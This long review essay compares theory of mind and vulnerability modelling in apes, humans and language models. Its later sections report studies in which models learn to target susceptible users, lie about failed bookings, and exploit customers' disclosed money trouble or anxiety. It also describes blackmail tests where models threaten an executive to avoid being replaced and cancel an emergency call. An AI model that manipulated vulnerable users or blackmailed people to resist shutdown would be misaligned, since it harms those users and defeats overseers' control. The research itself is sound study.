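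Largely the same heads did this job in two tasks that didn't involve a mind. One task was about a photograph that still shows the truck on Elm Avenue because it was taken before the truck moved. The other was about a copy of a Python list that keeps its old contents when the original changes. Across all the heads, effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with those in the photograph task and 0.90 with those in the Python task. Adding the signal from the photograph task while the model answered questions about beliefs shifted its answers slightly more than adding the signal from the belief task itself.

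Sahin and colleagues tested two medium-sized AI models on simple stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs. They conclude that the models solve both kinds of story with the same general-purpose mechanisms, though they haven't ruled out additional parts that deal only with beliefs. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. The largest AI models may work differently from the two tested.

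Other work describes how the retrieval might happen. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, proposed a mechanism that Sahin and colleagues liken to a pointer. The model attaches the same label to a stored fact and to the later point where it will need that fact, then uses the label to find it. Another signal controls whether a change affects a character's belief, depending on whether that character could see what another did. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) also attributes the separation of belief from reality to how a model directs information. However, its stories state outright who believes what, and they do not test whether the model can predict what anyone will do.

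These findings count against the idea that models have only memorised particular stories, but they don't show that a model has a human-like concept of belief. A mechanism for detecting that a record is out of date is more like the minimal system that Butterfill and Apperly proposed for apes, which tracks where someone last encountered an object. Such a mechanism could be enough to exploit a rival's mistake about where something is, but not to work out what the rival feels about losing it.

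### How this differs from the logical problem in apes

The dispute resembles the logical problem in ape research. A chimpanzee might follow a rule about lines of sight without any concept of seeing, and a language model might likewise follow a rule that links a story's wording to the usual answer without any concept of belief. Another success on the same kind of test does little to settle whether either has the concept.

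Unlike chimpanzees, large language models have read what people write about minds. A model has probably read many versions of the Maxi story, along with articles explaining the right answer, so its correct answer is weaker evidence that it can model beliefs than an ape's would be. It is also hard to devise a test as unfamiliar as the goggles test, because an experimenter can seldom be sure that a model has read nothing similar.

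But models may also have learned something general from their training text. Novels and ordinary conversation are full of people who act on mistaken beliefs, and learning from them how beliefs lead to actions is a legitimate way to learn it. The three-year-olds who began to lie after researchers taught them concepts for mental states had also learned from what other people told them. Whether a model can apply what it learned about beliefs to a new case matters more than where it learned it.

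Unlike chimpanzees, a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing. It has to work out from descriptions that people can see through a transparent bag, which may be why models had so much trouble when Ullman made the bag in the test transparent.

Models are much easier to investigate than chimpanzees, however. Researchers can check whether a model represents a belief between reading a story and answering a question about it, and whether changing that representation changes the answer. Nobody can copy a signal from one chimpanzee's brain into another's and see whether it begs from a different person. Researchers can also test models on thousands of newly generated stories, or against opponents whose beliefs the researchers know exactly. Experiments can therefore partly answer whether a model uses a rule or a representation, although people may still disagree about which representations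 should be called beliefs.

### How training could produce the ability

If a language model has a theory of mind, or something that serves the same function, it probably comes from training, since developers don't usually program one in.

The most obvious way for a model to learn to track beliefs is by learning to predict text. When Maxi comes home hungry in a story, the next sentence depends on where he thinks the chocolate is, so a model that tracks his belief will predict it better. Training strengthens whatever improves prediction. Keller and Eisenmann reject the argument that such a simple objective can produce only memorised patterns. A related result supports them. According to Sahin and colleagues, Ravfogel and others argue that small models learn to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to appear together, which makes the distinction useful for prediction.

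Later training may help too. Zhu and colleagues found signs that larger models trained to follow instructions represent beliefs more reliably. Sahin and colleagues do not know at which stage of training the attention heads they studied acquired their role.

Playing against other agents could also reward the ability to model beliefs. Xie and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which agents learned by trial and error in an environment where it helped to know what others knew. Agents that modelled others' mental states did better than those that didn't, though not as well as agents that the researchers told about those states. But an agent may find an easier way to win than tracking beliefs, much as a chimpanzee might learn to get food from a rival by behaviour reading. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on good moves from past games of hide-and-seek. As seeker against the most sophisticated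 opponent in its training, it went from losing 13.5 points a match to winning 2.3, but its estimates of what opponents believed remained worse than always guessing 50%.

The opponent probably affects which of these an agent learns, because a predictable opponent gives it little reason to learn about beliefs. Another model that Xie and colleagues trained won more than 33 points a match against an opponent that simply repeated a choice after winning and changed it after losing. The model roughly broke even against the most sophisticated of the programmed opponents and lost heavily to GPT-5.4.

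Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. A model that can tell what a user wants or has misunderstood should tend to get better ratings, so this training could reward some understanding of users' minds. It could equally reward a pleasant manner that nearly everyone rates highly. There is little direct evidence about which of these happens.

Training on examples of social behaviour has had mixed results. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on social scenarios, recorded conversations and demonstrations by another model, and its success rate with the household robot rose from 26.8% to 52.9%. Most of the improvement came from carrying out its decisions properly. Before training, it had often written a reply without issuing the command to make the robot speak. It improved least on episodes involving several people with different knowledge and goals.

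## How people recognise what would hurt someone

Vulnerability modelling means working out what would hurt, frighten or sway a particular person. Knowing exactly what the person believes may not be enough. It also requires understanding what they need, prefer, fear and depend on, and predicting how a given act would affect them.

### More than knowing what someone believes

Someone could pass every false-belief test and still not know what would hurt a particular person. Suppose the worker backstage is very good at these tests. If the organiser moves a colleague's notes while she is out of the room, the worker knows she will look for them in the old place. He can even work out where she thinks the organiser expects her to look. But she hides her stage fright well and nobody has told him about it, so he would expect news of a hostile audience to irritate her, or perhaps to make her try harder.

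Someone better at working out beliefs would still not know what a particular speaker fears. What people believe about the notes depends mostly on what they have seen and heard, so almost anyone who missed the move will look in the old place. Fears vary much more from person to person. Two speakers could believe the same lie equally, and only one might panic.

The worker could make a crude threat knowing only that almost everyone dislikes pain and public embarrassment. For a more specific one, he has to learn about this colleague in particular. He might watch her before earlier talks or hear about her from others. She might also confide in him, which is why the people she trusts most are often the ones best able to hurt her.

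People can know what would upset someone without being able to reason about false beliefs. *Empathy in Primates and Other Mammals* (de Waal, 2011) cites research in which children understood others' feelings, needs and desires at two or three, but passed the usual theory-of-mind tests only at about four. Telling someone a lie in order to upset them takes both abilities.

### Help that fits the individual

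Much of the evidence about this ability in apes comes from acts of kindness. In *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005), de Waal describes Kuni, a bonobo at Twycross Zoo in England, who got hold of a stunned starling. Her keeper was afraid she would hurt it and urged her to let it go. Kuni carried it to the top of the tallest tree and wrapped her legs around the trunk to free her hands. Then she spread the bird's wings and threw it towards the edge of the enclosure. The bird fell short, and Kuni guarded it from a curious young ape. De Waal's essay *The empathic ape* reports that it had recovered and flown away by the end of the day.

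De Waal calls this targeted helping, which is help that fits another individual's specific needs in a new situation. Throwing another bonobo out of a tree would not have helped it, but Kuni had often seen birds fly, and de Waal thinks she had some notion of what would be good for one. This was a single incident, though, and she may have been playing. In a more ordinary case he describes, Peony, an elderly chimpanzee with arthritis, was struggling to climb up to a group that had gathered for grooming, and a younger, unrelated female put both hands on her behind and pushed her up.

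Macaques seem to be worse at this. At Jigokudani Park in Japan, wardens keep first-time macaque mothers out of the hot springs because these mothers tend to drown their infants by accident, going underwater without paying attention to the infant they are carrying. De Waal says the mothers learn to avoid this over time, and he takes their early mistakes as a sign that they do not automatically see the situation from the infant's perspective.

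Kuni could have harmed the starling with the same knowledge she used to help it. If she understood that a bird needs its wings to get away, she also knew what to damage to keep it from escaping. A vulnerability model consists of predictions about how different actions will affect someone, and these are equally useful for helping and harming. Knowing about the stage fright could help a rival invent a hostile audience or prompt a friend to make sure there is a friendly face in the front row.

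Nadezhda Ladygina-Kohts, who raised a young chimpanzee called Joni in Moscow in the early twentieth century, used his concern for her to control him. When Joni escaped to the roof of her house, she could bring him down more reliably by pretending to cry than by offering rewards or making threats. He would rush over, look around as if for whoever had upset her, and gently touch her face. She had learned what would sway him and used it to deceive him, presumably for his own safety, but a thief could have used the same trick to catch him.

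De Waal reports that a macaque that loses to a dominant member of its troop may turn on a vulnerable younger relative of its attacker. This requires some grasp of who is related to whom, but the macaque could have picked up the habit without considering how the attacker would feel. A student essay, Serendip's *Oh cruel world*, recounts de Waal's description of captive chimpanzees that lured chickens with bread and then poked them with sharp wire. The chimpanzees knew enough about what chickens want to bring them within reach.

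He also accepts that people can understand others without caring about them. In the 2011 chapter, he writes that psychopaths may be capable of a kind of perspective-taking that resembles empathy on the surface, but that they have no emotional investment in the other person.

Whether helping or harming takes more understanding depends on the case. Kuni would have needed much less understanding to kill the starling than to get it into the air. But a helper can usually ask someone what she needs, while a person who expects an attack has good reason to hide her weaknesses. Hurting someone through her private fears may therefore require a better understanding of her vulnerabilities than most help does.

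### Bullies and indirect aggression

If hurting people skilfully depends on understanding them, successful bullies should understand others well. In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) tested how well 193 children aged seven to ten understood what characters in stories thought and felt. Ringleader bullies scored higher than the followers who helped them, their victims, and the children who defended the victims. This result conflicts with the popular stereotype of the bully as a strong child who is too dim to understand anyone.

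Jon Sutton studied 72 children from three schools in south-east London, and The Independent reported his description of "cold, effective bullies" who were good at understanding other people's minds. He said the ringleaders' advantage was in understanding thoughts, not feelings. Yet a bully has to anticipate feelings such as fear and shame to know what will hurt. Sutton also warned that some anti-bullying strategies used in schools might make bullies better at manipulating their victims.

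Younger bullies do not seem to share the ringleaders' advantage in understanding other people. In a doctoral thesis on young children, Monks (2000) found that the bullies were physically strong and socially rejected but did not have a superior theory of mind. Small children may bully mainly by force, which takes little insight. Leading a gang for several years may also teach a child how other people think, so the understanding could be partly a result of the bullying. Sutton's study used stories about invented characters, so the scores do not show how much the ringleaders knew about their own victims.

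Indirect aggression, such as spreading rumours or turning a group against someone, should require more social understanding than hitting. Consistent with this, Björkqvist and colleagues (2000), in *Social intelligence minus empathy = aggression?*, found that social intelligence, roughly skill at understanding and handling people, was most strongly related to indirect aggression, less strongly to verbal aggression and least to physical aggression. When they controlled for empathy, social intelligence correlated more strongly with every kind of aggression and less strongly with peaceful ways of resolving conflict.

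The title makes this sound as though social intelligence turns into aggression once empathy is gone. The arithmetic is less dramatic. Suppose, with invented figures, that social intelligence correlates at 0.6 with empathy and 0.1 with aggression, and that empathy correlates at −0.3 with aggression. Among people with equal empathy, the correlation between social intelligence and aggression is then

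(0.1 − 0.6 × (−0.3)) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ 0.37.

Any positive correlation would rise in this way if empathy correlated positively with social intelligence and negatively with aggression. The increase is consistent with empathy restraining socially skilled people, but it does not show that they use their skill to hurt anyone. The order of the three kinds of aggression is better evidence, because we would expect that order if subtler attacks required more understanding.

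Vidmar and Avsec (2012) came to a similar view in *Social intelligence, empathy, and aggressive behavior*, a later study of 187 high-school students. They concluded that socially intelligent people who are not inclined to take others' perspective can misuse their abilities, chiefly their ability to process social information, for covert aggression, which other people are less likely to punish.

### Judging a victim from a walk

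Other researchers have studied people with psychopathic traits. Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes manipulativeness, callousness and impulsivity, which people can have to different degrees. The checklist that clinicians use with offenders divides these traits into two factors. Factor 1 covers lying, manipulation, shallow emotion and lack of empathy, and Factor 2 covers irresponsible, impulsive and criminal behaviour.

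Research from 1981 suggested that victims of crime have a characteristic way of walking. Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009), in *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, showed 47 male students in Canada short films of people walking and asked how vulnerable each person was to a mugging. The researchers compared the answers with whether the walkers had been victims. Students with higher psychopathy scores were more accurate.

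Book, Costello and Camilleri (2013), in *Psychopathy and Victim Selection*, repeated the experiment with 47 inmates of a maximum-security prison in Ontario. Inmates with higher Factor 1 scores were more accurate. They were also more likely to mention the person's walk when explaining their judgements, which had not been true of the students. Other inmates more often cited sex, build or the ability to fight back, according to Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's summary of the study (2015).

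Later studies have found the association again. Ritchie, Blais and Forth (2019), in *"Evil" intentions*, found it among 126 undergraduates. *The convergence of psychopathy, self-rated vulnerability, and other-rated vulnerability* reports an experiment in which 70 men rated the vulnerability of 12 women filmed walking down a hallway. Men with higher psychopathy scores gave ratings closer to the women's own. Accuracy was associated with Factor 2 and the total score, whereas among the inmates it was associated with Factor 1. The same study found no significant correlation between different types of victimisation and the body-language cues it examined, which casts some doubt on the assumption that victims walk in a recognisable way.

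The finding that psychopathic people are better at this task has some support, but it is unclear which traits are responsible. The task is also narrow. A mugger who can tell from a woman's walk that she is an easy target has learned something about her body and perhaps her confidence, possibly by behaviour reading, but not what she is afraid of or whom she loves. The worker backstage could be excellent at choosing someone to mug and still be unable to spoil his colleague's talk.

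### Taking another's perspective when it is useful

In 2018 the psychologist Lindsey Drayton and her colleagues published a study of whether psychopathic prisoners take other people's perspectives automatically. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) describes the task they used. A figure called an avatar stands in a room with dots on the walls, and the participant has to report how many dots either he or the avatar can see. When the two counts differ, people are usually slower to give the avatar's count, because their own view interferes. They are also slower to give their own count, even though the avatar's view is irrelevant. This second delay suggests that they register the avatar's view without trying to.

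The psychopathic prisoners showed the usual interference from their own view but less interference from the avatar's. They could still give the avatar's view accurately when the researchers asked for it. Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopaths can consider others' thoughts but do so only if it serves a goal (Medical Xpress, 2018). This resembles the earlier finding that psychopathic offenders empathised when researchers encouraged them to, but not spontaneously. It would also suit someone who wants to exploit people, because he could work out what another person thinks when he needs to, without her point of view getting in his way the rest of the time.

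The results from the prisoners call for caution. *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* notes that the study of the prisoners was the only earlier one to use the dot task with psychopathy. Researchers also dispute whether the task measures perspective-taking at all. A figure that faces one wall may just draw people's attention to that wall, an explanation that Gardner and Thorn set out to examine in *Submentalizing*. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, used a different task and found just as much interference in a condition with no social content. If the attention explanation is right, the prisoners may have been less distracted by the avatar, which would be weak evidence of how they think of other people. The dispute does not affect the finding that they answered accurately when asked, but counting the dots someone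 can see is very different from knowing what would hurt him.

People with more psychopathic traits tend to do slightly worse on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of −0.126, so the traits accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation was about the same for tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings. Song and colleagues calculated that a study would need about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Most of the studies were much smaller, so it is unsurprising that their results conflict.

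A more recent study points the other way. In *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025) showed 92 adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked them 45 questions about what the characters were thinking and feeling. People who scored higher on "meanness", which covers callousness and lack of remorse, made fewer mistakes. They were better on questions about thoughts and less inclined to read too much into what the characters did, but they were not significantly better on questions about feelings. The average meanness score was 44, and the highest was 57. These scores are surprisingly high for healthy young adults, and the researchers acknowledge that their averages were above those in other Western samples. The result should be replicated before it is given much weight against 42 earlier studies.

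### Knowing without feeling

Psychopathic people differ most clearly from others in how much they care. *Feeling, caring, knowing* compared how much boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and other boys said they would mind the consequences of an aggressive act. The boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about the victim's feelings than the autistic boys or the comparison group did, especially when the aggression was a deliberate way of getting something. The boys with psychopathic tendencies and the autistic boys had different difficulties with empathy, and boys who had behaviour problems but were not callous had neither.

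Psychopathic people may be able to imagine a victim's pain when asked to and still not care about it. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored high on the psychopathy checklist. Healthy people usually feel empathy and concern when they imagine how someone else feels, but imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the prisoners with psychopathy. Brain activity is an indirect measure of feeling, so this evidence is only suggestive.

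Psychopathic people may also use a different process to recognise what others feel. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review of this research, describes two studies in which they judged other people's feelings as accurately as the comparison groups did, but with different patterns of brain activity. Perhaps they infer those feelings from general knowledge and the situation, while most people also draw on some feeling of their own.

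De Waal's theory of empathy predicts that this is difficult. He compares empathy to a Russian doll, with the automatic sharing of emotions at its core and perspective-taking as an outer layer that cannot exist without it. Without the core, he argues, people would not understand what moves others. Song and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits understood others slightly less well, which is the direction he predicts. But the effect was so small that most of their understanding must survive a considerable loss of feeling. De Waal could reply that even psychopaths have some of the core, or that they had more of it as children, when they were learning what upsets people.

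People who lack affective empathy therefore do not seem to have special insight into others, but they keep most of the ordinary insight. A more direct test would ask people to predict what would most upset a particular friend or colleague, and check the answers with that person. These experiments instead tested knowledge of story characters, strangers and avatars, whereas the worker backstage can draw on years of knowing his colleague.

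## Whether AI systems can detect and exploit vulnerability

The worker backstage has known his colleague for years, but a language model usually knows a person only from what they type and any notes it has kept from earlier conversations. If the nervous speaker asked a chatbot to help her rehearse, it could exploit her stage fright only if it noticed the fear, predicted what would trigger it and acted on that prediction. Models pick up a good deal about people, and some will use what a person discloses to push them towards a bad choice. It is less clear how much knowing someone helps a model influence them.

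### What models infer about users

Researchers call a language model's inferences about its user a "user model". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes the gym and lifting heavy weights. The researchers made a model fill in a Wikipedia-style box about this user, which forced it to state a gender, and then traced the parts of the network that contributed to the answer. They needed a contrived task because their method works backwards from the model's output. The inferences also have no fixed position in the text, which makes them hard to find in an ordinary conversation.

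In 2024 Yida Chen and co-authors reported that probes of the internal activity of Meta's Llama-2-Chat could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier given only short runs of text from the conversations, with no access to the model, scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal the attribute. When a user mentions her grandchildren, any reader can tell her age from the text, so a probe can recover it whether or not the model has inferred it. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

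A model can also encode information about a person without that information affecting its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name at the end of a message and whether the writing style was associated with men or women. Probes identified the gender of the name 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the writing style more than 97% of the time. Only the writing style affected the model's answers.

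Knowing what someone feels is more useful for hurting them than knowing their demographics. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that probes could recover a user's emotion from a model's internal activity better than the model could name it when asked, though the gap narrowed in larger models. A small model may therefore detect more about a user's emotions than its answers show.

Knowing more about a user doesn't always help a model understand emotions. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% on a test of emotional understanding with no information about the user, 80% with a stored profile of an advantaged user, and 77% with a profile of a disadvantaged user. The profiles presumably distracted or biased it. Knowing a speaker's job and religion does little to help someone upset her unless they also know what follows from those facts.

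Some inferences that models make about users already disadvantage those users, even though no one intends harm. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites evidence that models answer less accurately when the user seems less able to judge the answer.

### Whether knowing someone makes a model more persuasive

If a model can infer what would sway a particular person, it should be more persuasive when it has personal information about them. Researchers can test this by giving the model that information in some conversations and withholding it in others.

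*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the best-known result, a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and others. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters who lacked the information. If the human debaters persuaded 30% of people, GPT-4 would persuade about 44%. The figure mixes the effect of knowing the opponent with the difference between GPT-4 and people.

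A far bigger study found almost no benefit from using personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also used details such as age, gender and party. Personal information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point.

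Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Training open models to choose the replies most likely to persuade added 2.3 points. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by producing many claims that would work on nearly anyone, which requires little insight into the individual.

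The study may still understate what models can do with personal knowledge. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so even a model given no profile of its partner could learn something about them and adapt. Political opinions may also depend less on private fears than a decision such as whether to give a talk.

Misjudging someone seems to make them harder to persuade. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of written appeals for donations. When a model tailored appeals to the reader, they raised more than generic appeals in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

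Physiological data may reveal more about a person than a questionnaire does. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets and had each of them argue with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot about four opinions they held. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. After the researchers told them, the gap shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Across all the conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side, on a seven-point scale, when it had the data.

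The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the chatbot that had it was also instructed to infer the participant's state and adjust its tone, and the other chatbot wasn't. Participants may have responded to its attempts to adapt, even if it read their pulse badly. It also asked fewer questions, which might have made it sound more confident. The researchers didn't test whether it inferred anyone's emotions correctly.

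Deliberate manipulation is not clearly more effective than ordinary argument. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies that Google DeepMind researchers ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and others read cards that favoured one side. The model always had a hidden goal, and in one version it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

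In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's opinions more than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions. In the other domains, the manipulative version did better on some measures, such as reversing more people's preferences about supplements. Overall, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the model's success. If the model had worked out what would frighten each person, its appeals to fear should have helped it more on policy than they did.

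All these experiments measure how well models can sway people, which is only part of vulnerability modelling. None asked a model to predict what would most distress a participant, and researchers could hardly have tested such a prediction on participants. The DeepMind team note that causing participants real harm would be indefensible. Most of the evidence about models exploiting people's weaknesses therefore comes from simulated users and fictional companies.

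### Learning to target susceptible users

Developers have good reasons to train models on users' ratings, which are free and show what customers like. But people sometimes like replies that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would learn from such ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. In most of the experiments, a second copy of this model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the first model towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with new users.

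The model was trained in four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wanted encouragement to continue. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The other two involved advice about a risky choice and questions about politics. When every user rewarded bad replies, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage addictions, claim that failed bookings had gone through, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

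Since not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to gamble, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward a harmful reply. The rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes on each user's character, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating nearly everyone else properly.

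A small calculation with invented ratings shows why training would favour this. Suppose everyone gives sound advice a 6. Susceptible users give a harmful reply a 9, and other users give it a 1. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6.00 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful behaviour | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.16 |
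| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06 |

In this setup, where the model is trained on user ratings, harming people indiscriminately is a very poor strategy, but harming only the users who will reward it is slightly better than treating everyone well. Training only on the best and worst conversations may have magnified this small advantage. The ratings therefore reward a model for telling users apart, even though nobody instructed it to find the vulnerable ones.

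Such behaviour is hard to catch. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to stop the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

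### Vulnerability or just a cue for reward

The therapy model might have understood that gullible people are easy to lead, or it might have learned only that certain words in the notes predicted a high rating for a harmful reply. Follow-up experiments by Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on this.

In one experiment, Williams and colleagues removed the remarks about gullibility and made favourite colour the only difference between the groups. Susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the cue was gullibility. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to exploit, so here the model had evidently learned a cue for reward. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the model more careful, which would mean it had some grasp of what gullibility implies.

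In another version, the opening messages were the same for both groups, so the model had to tell them apart from their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. Relying on people's responses is closer to what a human manipulator does, but the model could still have been matching patterns in the replies, much as Peter learned which boy would cry.

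The model's written reasoning also offers tentative evidence. The researchers asked a trained model to think on a private scratchpad before replying to two versions of a user who differed only in character. Its reasoning seemed to identify the right grounds for treating them differently, although it had never been trained to explain itself. The model also nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. However, earlier work has shown that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the researchers used an extreme prompt to get more than vague replies.

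A better test would change the cue after training. If a model learned from notes that say "gullible", researchers could give it users who are never labeled that way but who ask the chatbot to make every decision for them. The model should target these users only if it represents susceptibility and hasn't just learned the word. Researchers could also look for a signal for susceptibility inside the model, as they have for beliefs, and check whether removing it stops the targeting. Garg's warning applies here too, because a probe might only detect the wording of the notes.

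All the users in this study were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial, but real ratings have similar flaws. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots for a commercial service, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and skip it when the chatbot asks a useful question early on. The developers decided that these signals were too easy to game to be used directly for training, so they used them only to help rank candidate replies. This is evidence that real ratings can reward pleasing people over helping them, but it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot has learned to pick out vulnerable users.

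### Using what a customer discloses

A more recent study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 existing models without special training, giving each the role of a company's customer assistant. In one case, an airline customer says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When it had hidden instructions from the airline to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

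The researchers built 540 scenarios like this and collected about 620,000 replies. They first found which option each model recommended by default, then made the other option the company's goal. Each customer disclosed anxiety, money trouble, ignorance of the subject or having nobody to talk to. A matching customer said the opposite, for example that money was no object.

A salesperson can exploit any fact about a customer, including wealth, so a matching customer is needed for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hidden goal raises the share of replies that exploit one customer's money trouble from 2% to 20%, and the share that exploit the matching customer's comfortable finances from 1% to 9%. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes any effect the goal has on both customers equally, and leaves a targeting effect of (20 − 2) − (9 − 1) = 10 percentage points.

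For the nine open models combined, the actual effect was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. The newest Gemini model tested showed larger effects of 21.6 and 19.4 points. Twelve of the 15 models used at least one of these weaknesses to push the company's goal. Whether the customer had anyone to talk to made no difference overall in the open models. These models used a customer's ignorance 3.4 points less than a customer's expertise, perhaps because they readily flatter expertise.

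Two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the goal of the company it was selling for in at most 2.1% of replies. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 31.3% when the goal was explicit, but it was less likely to exploit a customer's money trouble than a customer's financial security. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. A model can evidently use the same fact to protect someone or to exploit them, just as Kuni could have used what she knew about birds to hurt the starling.

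Nobody trained the models on these scenarios, so they can't have learned during the experiment which replies would succeed. The models also matched their appeals to the customer, mostly offering relief to anxious people and presenting the cost as a saving or an investment to people short of money. This suggests that they connect particular weaknesses with the arguments likely to exploit them. They may have learned those connections from the large amount of sales talk in their training text, without predicting how this customer would react. Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether anyone would have followed the advice.

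Some evidence suggests that people follow advice from AI systems with hidden objectives. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful.

### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported on a test of its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario. The model often threatened to expose private information about engineers it believed were planning to shut it down, as Nolan (2025) described in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Anthropic then extended the work to 16 models from several companies in a study called "Agentic Misalignment".

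The model acts as an agent with access to a fictional company's emails. From these it learns that a newer system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. According to The Decoder, nothing in the instructions told it to act maliciously. In the version that Heise's *Study* describes, the model threatened to send details of the affair to the board of directors and others unless the executive called off the replacement. Fortune (2025) and iAfrica report these rates:

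| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. In the earlier test, according to NDTV, Anthropic deliberately left Claude Opus 4 with only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values. iAfrica reports that models in the later study had potential alternatives, although the scenario still presented blackmail as a last resort. The emails also put a secret and a motive close together, which made blackmail easy to predict.

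The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as an estimate of how often an AI agent would blackmail its employer, but it is weaker against the claim that models can recognise and exploit a weakness. The models had to find the affair in the company's emails, connect it with the man who could stop the replacement, and expect that he would rather back down than let others find out. The test made this easy, because the emails revealed the affair and nearly everyone knows that people want to hide affairs. A blackmailer would need to know much more about the victim to discover a private fear, such as stage fright.

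The study also included a harm that requires no such knowledge. In a scenario that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls "particularly contrived", the executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and GPT-4.5 Preview in 7%. A model needs to know only that such conditions kill people, so its willingness to cause harm in these tests does not measure its insight into the victim.

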